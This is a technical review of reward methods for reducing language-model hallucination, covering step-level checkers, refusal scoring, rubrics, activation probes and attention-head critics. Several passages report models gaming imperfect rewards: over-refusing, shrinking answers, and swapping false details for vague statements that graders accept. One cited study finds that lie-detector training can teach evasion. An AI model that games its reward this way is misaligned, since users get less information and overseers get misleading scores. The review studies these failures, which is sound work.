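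Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, apply the checker to the model's reasoning. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to wrong reasoning steps. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the simplest form of reinforcement learning gets no signal from 99% of its attempts, and the standard deviation of the updates is about ten times their average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal at all. This argument explains well why learning would be unstable or stall, but it explains less clearly why a model would become less truthful than it was before training.

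Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), needs questions that come with a known answer and relevant Wikipedia passages. It treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. An entailment checker, HHEM-2.1, compares step $j$ with the passages and gives it a score $v_j$, which is 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" get 0. The reward for an output with $N$ steps is

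$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j,$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

GRPO would now give every word of the output the same advantage $A$, which is positive if the output scored above its group's average. FSPO changes this for each step:

$$\hat A_j=\begin{cases}|A|\,v_j & \text{if } v_j\neq 0\\ A & \text{if } v_j=0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose an output reaches the right answer in four steps. The passages support two of the steps, contradict one and don't settle the other. The output's reward is $1+\tfrac14(1+1-1+0)=1.25$. If that gives it an advantage of 0.8, the two supported steps and the unsettled one keep 0.8, but the contradicted step gets −0.8. Training makes the contradicted step less likely even though the final answer was right. In an output that scored below average, training still makes the supported steps more likely.

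The adjustment makes training depend on the checker's verdict on every sentence, much as Mask-DPO does for preference pairs. If the checker wrongly accepts a false sentence, the model learns it even when the whole output scored badly, so the error does more harm than it would in an averaged score. A true sentence also gets positive weight whether or not it helps answer the question. The supplied passages limit this problem, because a fact they don't mention can't count as supported.

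Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, for which only the final answer counted. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA measure how often a judge model rates an answer truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the correct answer from two options. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
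|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains on TruthfulQA and HalluQA are the most convincing, because the judges were GPT-3 and GPT-4 models that had no part in the training. HaluEval-QA is harder to interpret. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, but all three models scored below that before training, and one reasoning model that Li and Ng tested for comparison scored 11.6%. Scores that low suggest that many outputs didn't contain a usable choice, so part of the improvement may come from the models giving one more often.

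The table also doesn't separate the checker's effect from that of ordinary reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. Li and Ng did train two comparison versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one with plain GRPO and one with the step scores added to the reward but without the adjustment for each step. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, but they show this only as training curves and don't make the same comparison on the two benchmarks with separate judges. HaluEval-QA accuracy stopped improving after 2,000 factual training questions, and using 8,000 lowered accuracy in mathematics.

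*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) builds on this work and reports a smaller advantage against stronger competitors. Its method penalises unfaithful sentences in the reasoning of small models, using 8,000 questions from the same two datasets. It improved the faithfulness of answers by 1.73% over the best alternative. Even with a check on each sentence, training Qwen3-1.7B took 29 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for plain GRPO, because the model learned to write about an eighth as much text.

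*Only Say What You Know* uses Chen and colleagues' three-part reward as a baseline. The reward has terms for precision, detail and relevance.

### What developers say about their own models

The experiments so far used small models that anyone can download. Developers of large commercial models say less about their training, but one of them, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says it uses a detector as a reward. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge model trained to examine each sentence for factual claims without supporting evidence in the context. The judge "serves as a reward model to enhance overall faithfulness performance". It measures faithfulness to the material in front of the model, such as the output of a tool. The description doesn't mention any check against the web or give the judge's error rates.

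Kimi K2 was also trained on its own judgements of answers to open-ended requests. A copy of the model acted as a critic, comparing pairs of answers against written criteria. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* lists factuality among the qualities this is meant to improve, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and safety. During training, the team kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, expecting its judgement on those tasks to carry over to subjective ones.

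OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a fact-checker much like VeriScore, but only for evaluation. A language model with web access looks for factual errors in answers to questions typical of ChatGPT users. People who assessed the same claims agreed with the fact-checker 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the fact-checker tended to have caught more real errors than the people. By this measure, the share of claims with errors was 26% lower for the fast GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for the GPT-5 reasoning model than for o3.

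OpenAI says that reducing hallucinations, with and without browsing, was one of its aims in training GPT-5, but it doesn't say that the grader supplied a reward for this. In the same document, it does say that it used another automatic score as a reward in training. That score measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

xAI says that it focused on reducing factual hallucinations for information-seeking questions in the later stages of training Grok 4.1. The announcement, which OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1* reproduces in part, also says that the company used advanced reasoning models as reward models to evaluate answers at scale. It connects those reward models with style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, and doesn't name factuality among the things they scored.

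## Rewards that also count refusals and omissions

A claim detector scores only the claims an answer makes, so it cannot penalise omissions. Suppose a user asks for a biography of Mary Wollstonecraft and the model replies, "I don't have reliable information about her." The reply makes no claims about Wollstonecraft, so its score depends on how the developer wrote the reward. The precision formula that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, which adds 1 to the denominator, gives it 0, the same as a biography in which every claim is false. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 1, the same as a perfect biography. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who use such a reward, tell their verifier that leaving out information is not an error.

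### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $w$ and "I don't know" scores $s$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p+(1-p)w$ from answering, which is more than $s$ when

$$p>\frac{s-w}{1-w}.$$

The table applies this to five scoring schemes. The last three columns give the expected score for answering, and the better choice, when the model has a 5%, 60% or 95% chance of being right.

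| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | 5% chance | 60% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.05, answer | 0.60, answer | 0.95, answer |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.05, refuse | 0.60, answer | 0.95, answer |
| −1 | 0.4 | 70% | −0.90, refuse | 0.20, refuse | 0.90, answer |
| −4 | 0 | 80% | −3.75, refuse | −1.00, refuse | 0.75, answer |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.05, refuse | 0.60, refuse | 0.95, refuse |

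The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, under which even a wild guess has a higher expected score than a refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found this kind of marking in nine of ten popular benchmarks, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that it rewards unwarranted guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points for a threshold of 90%. *I-CALM* (2026) includes the third row's scores in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the fourth row to grade question-answering products without giving them the rule.

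These thresholds assume that the grader recognises wrong answers. If a detector accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, with $J=t-f$ as before, an answer passes with probability $f+Jp$. With $w=0$, answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing when $p>(s-f)/J$, so refusing can be the better choice only if the refusal score $s$ exceeds the false acceptance rate $f$. For the earlier detector with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, a guess that is certainly wrong still has an expected reward of 0.3, so a refusal score of 0.1 has no effect.

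### Training that removed refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested what happens when refusals get no reward. The reward came from a rule, not a hallucination detector. The rule gave 1 if the model's final answer to a mathematics problem exactly matched the known answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on questions that have no answer. All four refused less often than before, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%.

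They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions made by OpenAI's o3-mini, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. On these problems, only a refusal earned the reward. The three larger models now refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the smallest refused only 4%. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by 3 to 10 points on problems from a 2023 competition.

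The habit of refusing carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of them. But every test with answerable questions was in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also began refusing ordinary factual questions. Some labels were also wrong, since only 87% of o3-mini's changes worked as intended in a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand.

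### A small reward for refusing

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the rewards in the second row of the table for short answers, plus a score of −0.2 for answers in the wrong format. A quarter of its mathematics problems had no answer.

For long answers, the judge model GPT-OSS-120B checked every claim. An answer earned 1 if all its claims passed and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for formatting errors. A bare answer that is sure to pass therefore earns 0.8, so a detailed answer earns more on average only if its chance of passing is above 80%. If each claim passes independently with probability 98%, that chance stays above 80% for up to 11 claims, since $0.98^{11}\approx0.80$.

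The table shows two small models before and after training. SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions, and FACTS Grounding requires long answers based on a supplied document.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | MiMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics refused | 5.5% → 74.2% | 40.6% → 84.4% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 33.7% → 45.4% | 36.5% → 45.9% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9% → 28.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 2.7% → 1.8% | 1.9% → 2.2% |
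| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6% → 13.0% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
| LongFact, claims judged true | 89.9% → 97.3% | 84.7% → 91.2% |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 22.6 → 14.7 | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| FACTS Grounding, claims judged supported | 83.6% → 93.1% | 85.2% → 94.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, claims per answer | 8.5 → 4.2 | 14.2 → 5.4 |

Wrong answers fell sharply. On SimpleQA, the trained Qwen model attempted about 15% of the questions and got an eighth of those right, which is consistent with a reward that sets the confidence threshold for answering at just 10%.

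The long answers lost true claims as well as false ones. On FACTS Grounding, supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9 per answer for Qwen and from 12.1 to 5.1 for MiMo. On biographies, the share of Qwen's answers with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct. They read the biographies and found that the model had refused about 30% of the requests, so refusals could account for most of that rise.

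They tried two other ways to prevent answers with too little information. In one, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded the more informative one. This did not increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge penalized the errors in longer answers. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

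Whether the model refused also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, only half of the training questions included an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. When the test questions left out this instruction, the model refused none of the unanswerable ones.

### Full marks for refusing

The all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues corresponds to the last row of the table, because a refusal contradicts nothing and scores 1. By itself, this reward favours refusing whenever the model has any doubt. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, refusing instead raises the expected reward by $1-p$, which is 0.95 for a wild guess and 0.05 for an answer that is almost certainly right. Qwen3-8B rarely refused before training, so the KL penalty discourages refusals, and a moderate penalty can outweigh the gain where the model is nearly sure.

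The trained model refused selectively. When allowed to say "I don't know", it refused 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, and 28% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. These figures imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions, and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the researchers made the model guess, its accuracy was as high as before training, so training had not made it less able to answer.

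The next table compares this with the VeriScore reward, which is graded instead of all-or-nothing. The last column shows the average score on ten tests of general skills, including chat, mathematics and coding.

| Model | Reward | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 71.2% | 50.0% | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Graded | 43.6% | 41.1% | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing | 26.8% | 28.3% | 62.2 |
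| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.2% | 55.1% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Graded | 73.0% | 51.3% | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 46.6% | 37.3% | 58.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward led to fewer wrong answers than the graded reward and did less damage to general skills. The graded reward mostly hurt Qwen3-8B's chat quality, as already described, and barely changed its mathematics and coding. The skill scores need some caution because the researchers stopped training when the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%. They also stopped the graded runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage.

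Long answers kept more of their correct content than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who had removed the KL penalty, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Two-valued scoring alone is not enough to protect answer quality, which still suffered when Chen, Asai and colleagues gave 1 to every answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest.

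### A checklist for every question

*From Refuse to Richness* adds a checklist, or rubric, of what the answer to each question should contain, which none of the rewards above specifies. Its authors include all five from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash separately list the points a useful answer should cover, using the source document if there is one. GPT-OSS-120B then merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either of the first two models marked it as required, and optional otherwise.

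If an answer covers $r$ of $R$ required points and $o$ of $O$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if } r<R\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o}{O} & \text{if } r=R,\end{cases}$$

or 0.8 if it covers all the required points and the checklist has no optional ones. Suppose the checklist for Wollstonecraft has four required points and two optional ones. An answer with three required points and both optional ones scores 0.6, because optional points count only once the required ones are complete. An answer with all four required points and one optional point scores 0.9.

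The full reward combines coverage with a check for false or unsupported statements:

$$R_{\text{total}}=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,P.$$

$G$ is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences in the answer and 0 otherwise. $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the untrained model.

This changes when a detailed answer scores higher than an empty one. A reply with no claims and no coverage scores 0.5. A preferred answer with $C=0.8$ scores $0.42+0.5q$, where $q$ is the chance that every sentence passes, so it scores higher than the empty reply when $q$ is above 16%. If $G$ were the only reward, it could never do so. But $G$ drops to 0 at the first bad sentence, and further bad sentences don't lower the reward. If an answer is going to contain at least one error anyway, the model can raise its reward only by covering more points or winning the comparison, even if it has to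 guess.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 questions, half of them with a source document, and compared five rewards. One reward adapted the three-part reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, replacing factual precision with $G$. The table gives the Qwen results. "Clean" is the share of answers with $G=1$, averaged over four tests and two judges. The table also includes two tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new information in the prompt, and the last column gives the win rate on creative writing against a fixed model.

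| Reward | Clean answers | Coverage, four tests | Coverage, without closed-book biographies | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| $G$ only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 43.3% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| $G$, detail, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| $G$, checklist | 25.8% | 48.0% | 62.8% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
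| $G$, checklist, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 65.3% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 71.2% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

Rewarding only $G$ nearly doubled the share of clean answers, but the model made 27% fewer claims and its win rate on creative writing halved. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, this reward made answers so much shorter that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. They did not count refusals, so the evidence that models learned to avoid answering comes from answer length, the number of claims and coverage.

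The published averages overstate Qwen's loss of coverage. On biographies written without a source ("closed-book"), coverage fell from 39% to between 4% and 5% under all five rewards, including the one for coverage alone. The untrained DeepSeek model also scored about 5%, so the researchers may have tested the untrained Qwen model under different conditions. With these biographies excluded from the averages, rewarding only $G$ lowers coverage by 5 points instead of 12.5, and the reward for detail and preference raises it by 6 points instead of lowering it. The second result weakens the paper's claim that general measures of richness do not help, although the full reward raises coverage more, by 17 points.

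The share of clean answers also makes the full reward look worse than it is, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. On FACTS Grounding, answers had 4.6 claims each after training on $G$ only, and 81% of them were clean. After training on the full reward, answers had about 15 claims each, and 58% were clean. If errors are independent, about 96% of claims pass in both cases, compared with 92% before training. The full reward may therefore have made individual claims about as reliable as training on $G$ only did, while keeping far more of them.

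On the DeepSeek model, the full reward raised clean answers from 21% to 38% and coverage from 36% to 46%. The two rewards without a checklist raised clean answers further, to about 50%, but cut coverage to 16% and 22%. The paper's summary and detailed results are inconsistent about which of these two rewards had which coverage figure, and about the exact gains from the full reward.

### The checklist needs a judge too

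Rubrics reward the model for including information that a claim detector ignores, but they also make training depend on a second judgement. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a single call to a judge model labels every sentence and decides which checklist points the answer covers. Training and evaluation use the same prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, list three biases that such judges must be protected from: sensitivity to the order of the options, a preference for long answers, and mixing up separate criteria. Asking for both judgements in one call increases the risk of mixing up criteria.

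The two judges used in the evaluation often gave different coverage scores. For biographies that the untrained Qwen model wrote with a source text, Gemini scored coverage at 82% and GPT-OSS scored it at 36%. After training on $G$ only, Gemini's score fell to 68%, while GPT-OSS's rose to 53%.

The checklist can also be wrong. Half of the training questions had no source document, so their required points are only as accurate as GPT-5.4 and Gemini. If one of those points is false, the model earns coverage for repeating it, and a judge that makes the same error will accept the sentence. Even a correct checklist can require facts that a small model never learned. The KLCF method avoids this by listing only facts that the base model stated and a checker confirmed. The checklists in *From Refuse to Richness* are not limited in this way, which may be one reason training on coverage alone more than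 halved the share of clean answers.

A lenient coverage judge rewards longer answers and a strict claim detector rewards shorter ones, so their effects on length may partly offset each other, but both judges' mistakes remain. A weak coverage judge may also become less reliable during training, as in the medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. *From Refuse to Richness* reports no human check of the coverage verdicts, so its coverage gains depend on judges that sometimes differ from each other by more than the gains.

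## Probes inside the model as the reward

Getting a reward from a probe takes much less compute than getting one from a judge model or a web search, because the probe reads activations that a model computes anyway. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used a probe to filter training text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to supply the reward in online reinforcement learning. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

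The method assumes that a model's activations carry signs of an error even when the model goes on to make it. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the research, suggests several possible reasons. Because the model also writes fiction, it may not reliably identify when the user wants facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that detect an error may have little influence on the parts that choose the words.

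### Teaching probes to imitate a fact-checker

The training set has about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma answered each question four times, with instructions to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then listed the checkable claims and looked them up on the web in two separate runs. If the runs disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. This gave labels for about 5 million claims, of which 65.5% were supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% undecided.

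Prasad and colleagues then prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Untrained Gemma kept 39% of the claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Its retractions withdrew the right thing 69% of the time, but it retracted only 13% of the claims.

Four probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations:

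- The localisation probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates how likely a claim is to be unsupported.
- The correction probe estimates how likely a correction is to fix the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates how likely a retraction is to withdraw the part that was wrong.

### Rewarding the repair of a claim

During training, Gemma writes an answer, and the localisation and classification probes pick out claims with an estimated chance of at least 70% of being unsupported. In a separate prompt, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation of the answer. It makes 32 attempts per claim. Training then compares these attempts with one another, as in GRPO. Suppose Gemma has written that Mary Wollstonecraft died in 1798:

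| Attempt | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | "Actually, she died in 1797." | 0.10 to 0.95, from the correction probe |
| Retract the claim | "Actually, I'm not sure she died in 1798." | 0.07 to 0.62, from the retraction probe |
| Keep the claim | "She did die in 1798." | 0 |
| Vague reply | "Some of that may be wrong." | 0 |
| Unreadable or too long | – | −0.2 |

The original Gemma checks whether each attempt is readable and specific, and a correction that is not specific enough can get a reward of at most 0.65. A retraction that is sure to succeed gets 0.62, so a correction gets more only if the probe puts its chance of being right above 62%. This encourages the model to correct a claim when it is likely to get the correction right, and to retract the claim otherwise. Because retractions are easier to learn, an adjustable penalty lowers their reward whenever they make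 up more than 40% of repairs.

The reward comes from probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the text written by the model in training. The probes don't use the trained model's own activations, so that model can affect its reward only through what it writes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector's sensitivity and how close training keeps the model to its starting version.

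Prasad and colleagues consider the frozen copy an effective safeguard in their 360-step experiment, but say further training could change this. After training, the probes selected equally good repairs whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, so the finished system can run without the copy.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new questions about people, medicine, law and academic citations. In the full system, the probes check each answer as Gemma writes it. When they flag a claim, Gemma writes 32 possible repairs. After a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, Gemma adds the repair that the probes rate best to the text and continues from there. Hallucinations here are claims that Gemini labelled unsupported. The table gives averages per answer over three runs. The "after repairs" column subtracts the hallucinations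 that Gemma successfully repaired and adds the true claims that it wrongly changed.

| System | Claims | Hallucinations written | After repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 63.6 | 17.5 | – | – |
| Trained Gemma, no probes | 63.4 | 15.8 | – | 10% |
| Original Gemma with probes and repairs | 61.3 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma with probes and repairs | 59.1 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

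The headline reduction of 58% has three parts. Ten points come from the trained model's ordinary answers, and only this gain remains if no detector runs while the model is in use. Another 35 points come from inserting repairs as Gemma writes, which leads it to make fewer errors in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points come from the repairs themselves, minus the true claims they spoil.

The 10-point gain is small, but the reward scored only the repairs, not the ordinary answers. Learning to repair errors apparently made Gemma a little less likely to write them, without reducing the number of claims it made. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same corrections and retractions produced no such gain. With the probes running, the supervised model reduced errors by 39% in total, although Prasad and colleagues evaluated it only once.

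Much of the 35-point gain does not depend on training. Goodfire reports that untrained Gemma, using the same probes and with its own repairs placed in the text, reduces hallucinations by 24.9%, even though only about a fifth of its repairs succeed. Goodfire suggests that an early correction stops later claims from building on the error, and that having corrections in its own answer may make the model less likely to make further errors. Sampling 32 repairs instead of one adds only about 1.4 points to the total.

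### Following 100 hallucinations

On validation data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random unsupported claim above a random claim of any other kind 94% of the time. In use, its precision was 0.85 and its recall only 0.56. One reason for the gap is that AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, while the working system uses a single threshold of 0.7, which the researchers did not tune. The task is also harder in use, because the localisation probe has to find the claims, which Gemini had already marked in validation, and both probes read activations from the trained model rather than the original one.

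Of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model writes while the full system is running, the probes catch 56 and miss 44. Gemma fixes about 12 of the 56, correctly retracts about 20, and mishandles the other 24. For example, it invented a businessman and a company in its account of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court tax case. When the probes flagged this, it replied that the case did not seem to exist. About 68 of the 100 hallucinations remain, but the overall reduction is larger than about 32% because earlier repairs in each answer have already prevented many other hallucinations.

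The probes also flag about 0.9 true claims per answer, or roughly 2% of the non-hallucinated claims. With 44% false acceptances and 2% false rejections, $J$ is about 0.54. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims flagged by mistake, depending on the run. After training, it kept almost none, probably because keeping a claim earns no reward. One answer about contract law used a sculptor called Moreau, apparently as a made-up example, and the trained model "corrected" it by saying that no such sculptor was known. The system spoils about three true claims for every ten hallucinations it repairs. A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations, but the model would also give up more true claims.

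### Reading the activations or asking the model

A probe is worth training only if it does better than asking Gemma. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged hallucination. Picking one repair at random for each hallucination fixed or retracted 17% of them. Using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 to choose the repair raised this to 22%, and using the probes to choose among the same repairs raised it to 34%. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about repair quality that its ratings did not.

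In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also used Gemma's own ratings as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more. They blame Gemma's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with the final method, so the result is not a direct comparison.

Alternatives to a probe include stated ratings, the agreement among resampled answers, which FactTune-MC uses, and word probabilities, which take less compute than resampling. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence measures based on a model's output detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. Prasad and colleagues did not compare their probes with such measures. *Detection Without Correction* also tried to use a probe to correct errors without training the model, by pushing the model's activations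 along the direction that the probe associates with hallucination. This corrected none of the errors in seven models, so a probe can evidently recognise an error without providing a direct way to fix it.

### Side effects

Several earlier rewards raised factual precision by making answers shorter or less informative. Here the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With repairs in the text, the number fell to 59.1, but the share of claims that were hallucinated fell much more, from 28% to 16%. The count does not show whether the claims became less specific.

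Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop in accuracy from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other nine scores changed by one point or less. The mathematics result is not very informative, because the original model scored 23.3% on a test where Google reports 83.8% for the same model. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and scoring could explain such gaps.

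Gemini also compared 999 pairs of ordinary answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. This is reassuring about quality, but also means a 10% drop in hallucinations was too small to affect Gemini's overall choices.

The comparison left out answers with repairs in the text, where most of the reduction occurs. Phrases such as "actually, let me check that" repeatedly interrupt these answers. In about 3% of them, a wrong repair derailed the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail of the case, then said it had never heard of it, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

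### What the probes save

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps. That assumes 32,768 repairs per step and $35 per thousand searches. Running the probes and the other reward checks cost about $3,818 in computing time, or 90 times less. Goodfire's post gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run.

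These figures leave out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini verified 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price, and with one search per request, this would cost roughly $58,000. Including this cost reduces the saving for a single run from a factor of 90 to between five and six. Later runs can reuse the probes if they start from the same model, so the saving grows with each run. A different model would need new probes, unless its reward were computed from the original Gemma's activations.

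### One grader from start to finish

Gemini labelled the training claims, graded the repairs that the reward probes learned from, and judged the final results with the same prompts and search tools. The relabelled TRIVIA+ data showed that when one model both labels the training data and judges the results, its mistakes can be counted as successes. The risk is greatest for the 13 points from repairs, because training directly rewarded repairs that the probes predicted Gemini would approve. The 10-point gain on ordinary answers is less likely to be inflated in this way, because the reward never scored those answers.

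Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches and reviewing both the claim labels and the repair grades. This makes it unlikely that Gemini's labels were mostly wrong, but the researchers don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. They also made these checks throughout the project, not on matched answers from before and after training, so the audit cannot confirm the size of the reduction. Goodfire has published a selection of the answers with the flagged claims and repairs highlighted, so readers can check individual cases.

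The paper also prints 20 randomly chosen repairs, which show that the grading could be generous. Gemini marked seven of them as "fixed", but at least five of those seven replaced a false detail with a general statement instead of the correct detail. In one answer, Gemma had invented a perfumer at the Brazilian cosmetics company Natura. The repair said that the company relies on in-house teams and outside partners rather than a single identifiable perfumer. Gemini accepted this repair even though its own notes name a prominent in-house perfumer, Verônica Kato. Such repairs remove false information, but "fixed" suggests that they also supply the correct fact. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also favoured vague claims.

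### A reward from attention heads

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler internal signal for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from supplied passages. The system has three parts, each a small LoRA update to the same frozen model. One rewrites the question, one selects passages, and one writes the answer. All three receive the same reward.

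The signal comes from attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from other words into the processing of the current one. Each head outputs a list of numbers, and Jia and colleagues measure its overall size while the model processes the answer. They keep the heads whose output sizes best separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA. A small network, the critic, turns these sizes into a risk score $H$ between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed. The reward is

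$$R=F_1-0.08\,H,$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap in words between the answer and a reference answer. The critic can therefore lower the reward by at most 0.08, and it matters mainly when two answers match the reference about equally well. In the paper's example, a question asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. One answer gives only the year, while another adds the number of iron parts and rivets, which the passage never mentions.

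The table shows the share of RAGTruth answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain an unsupported claim. MMOA-RAG, the strongest comparison system, also trains three cooperating parts but has no reward for faithfulness.

| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% |

Answers also matched the references slightly better on average. But the table compares two separately built systems, so it does not isolate the critic's effect. When Jia and colleagues removed the critic from their own Qwen system, average $F_1$ fell from 49.0 to 46.4, but they do not report how often that version hallucinated. A second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar hallucination rates for the new system on two of the models, but it did not score MMOA-RAG, so its results do not confirm the improvement over that system.

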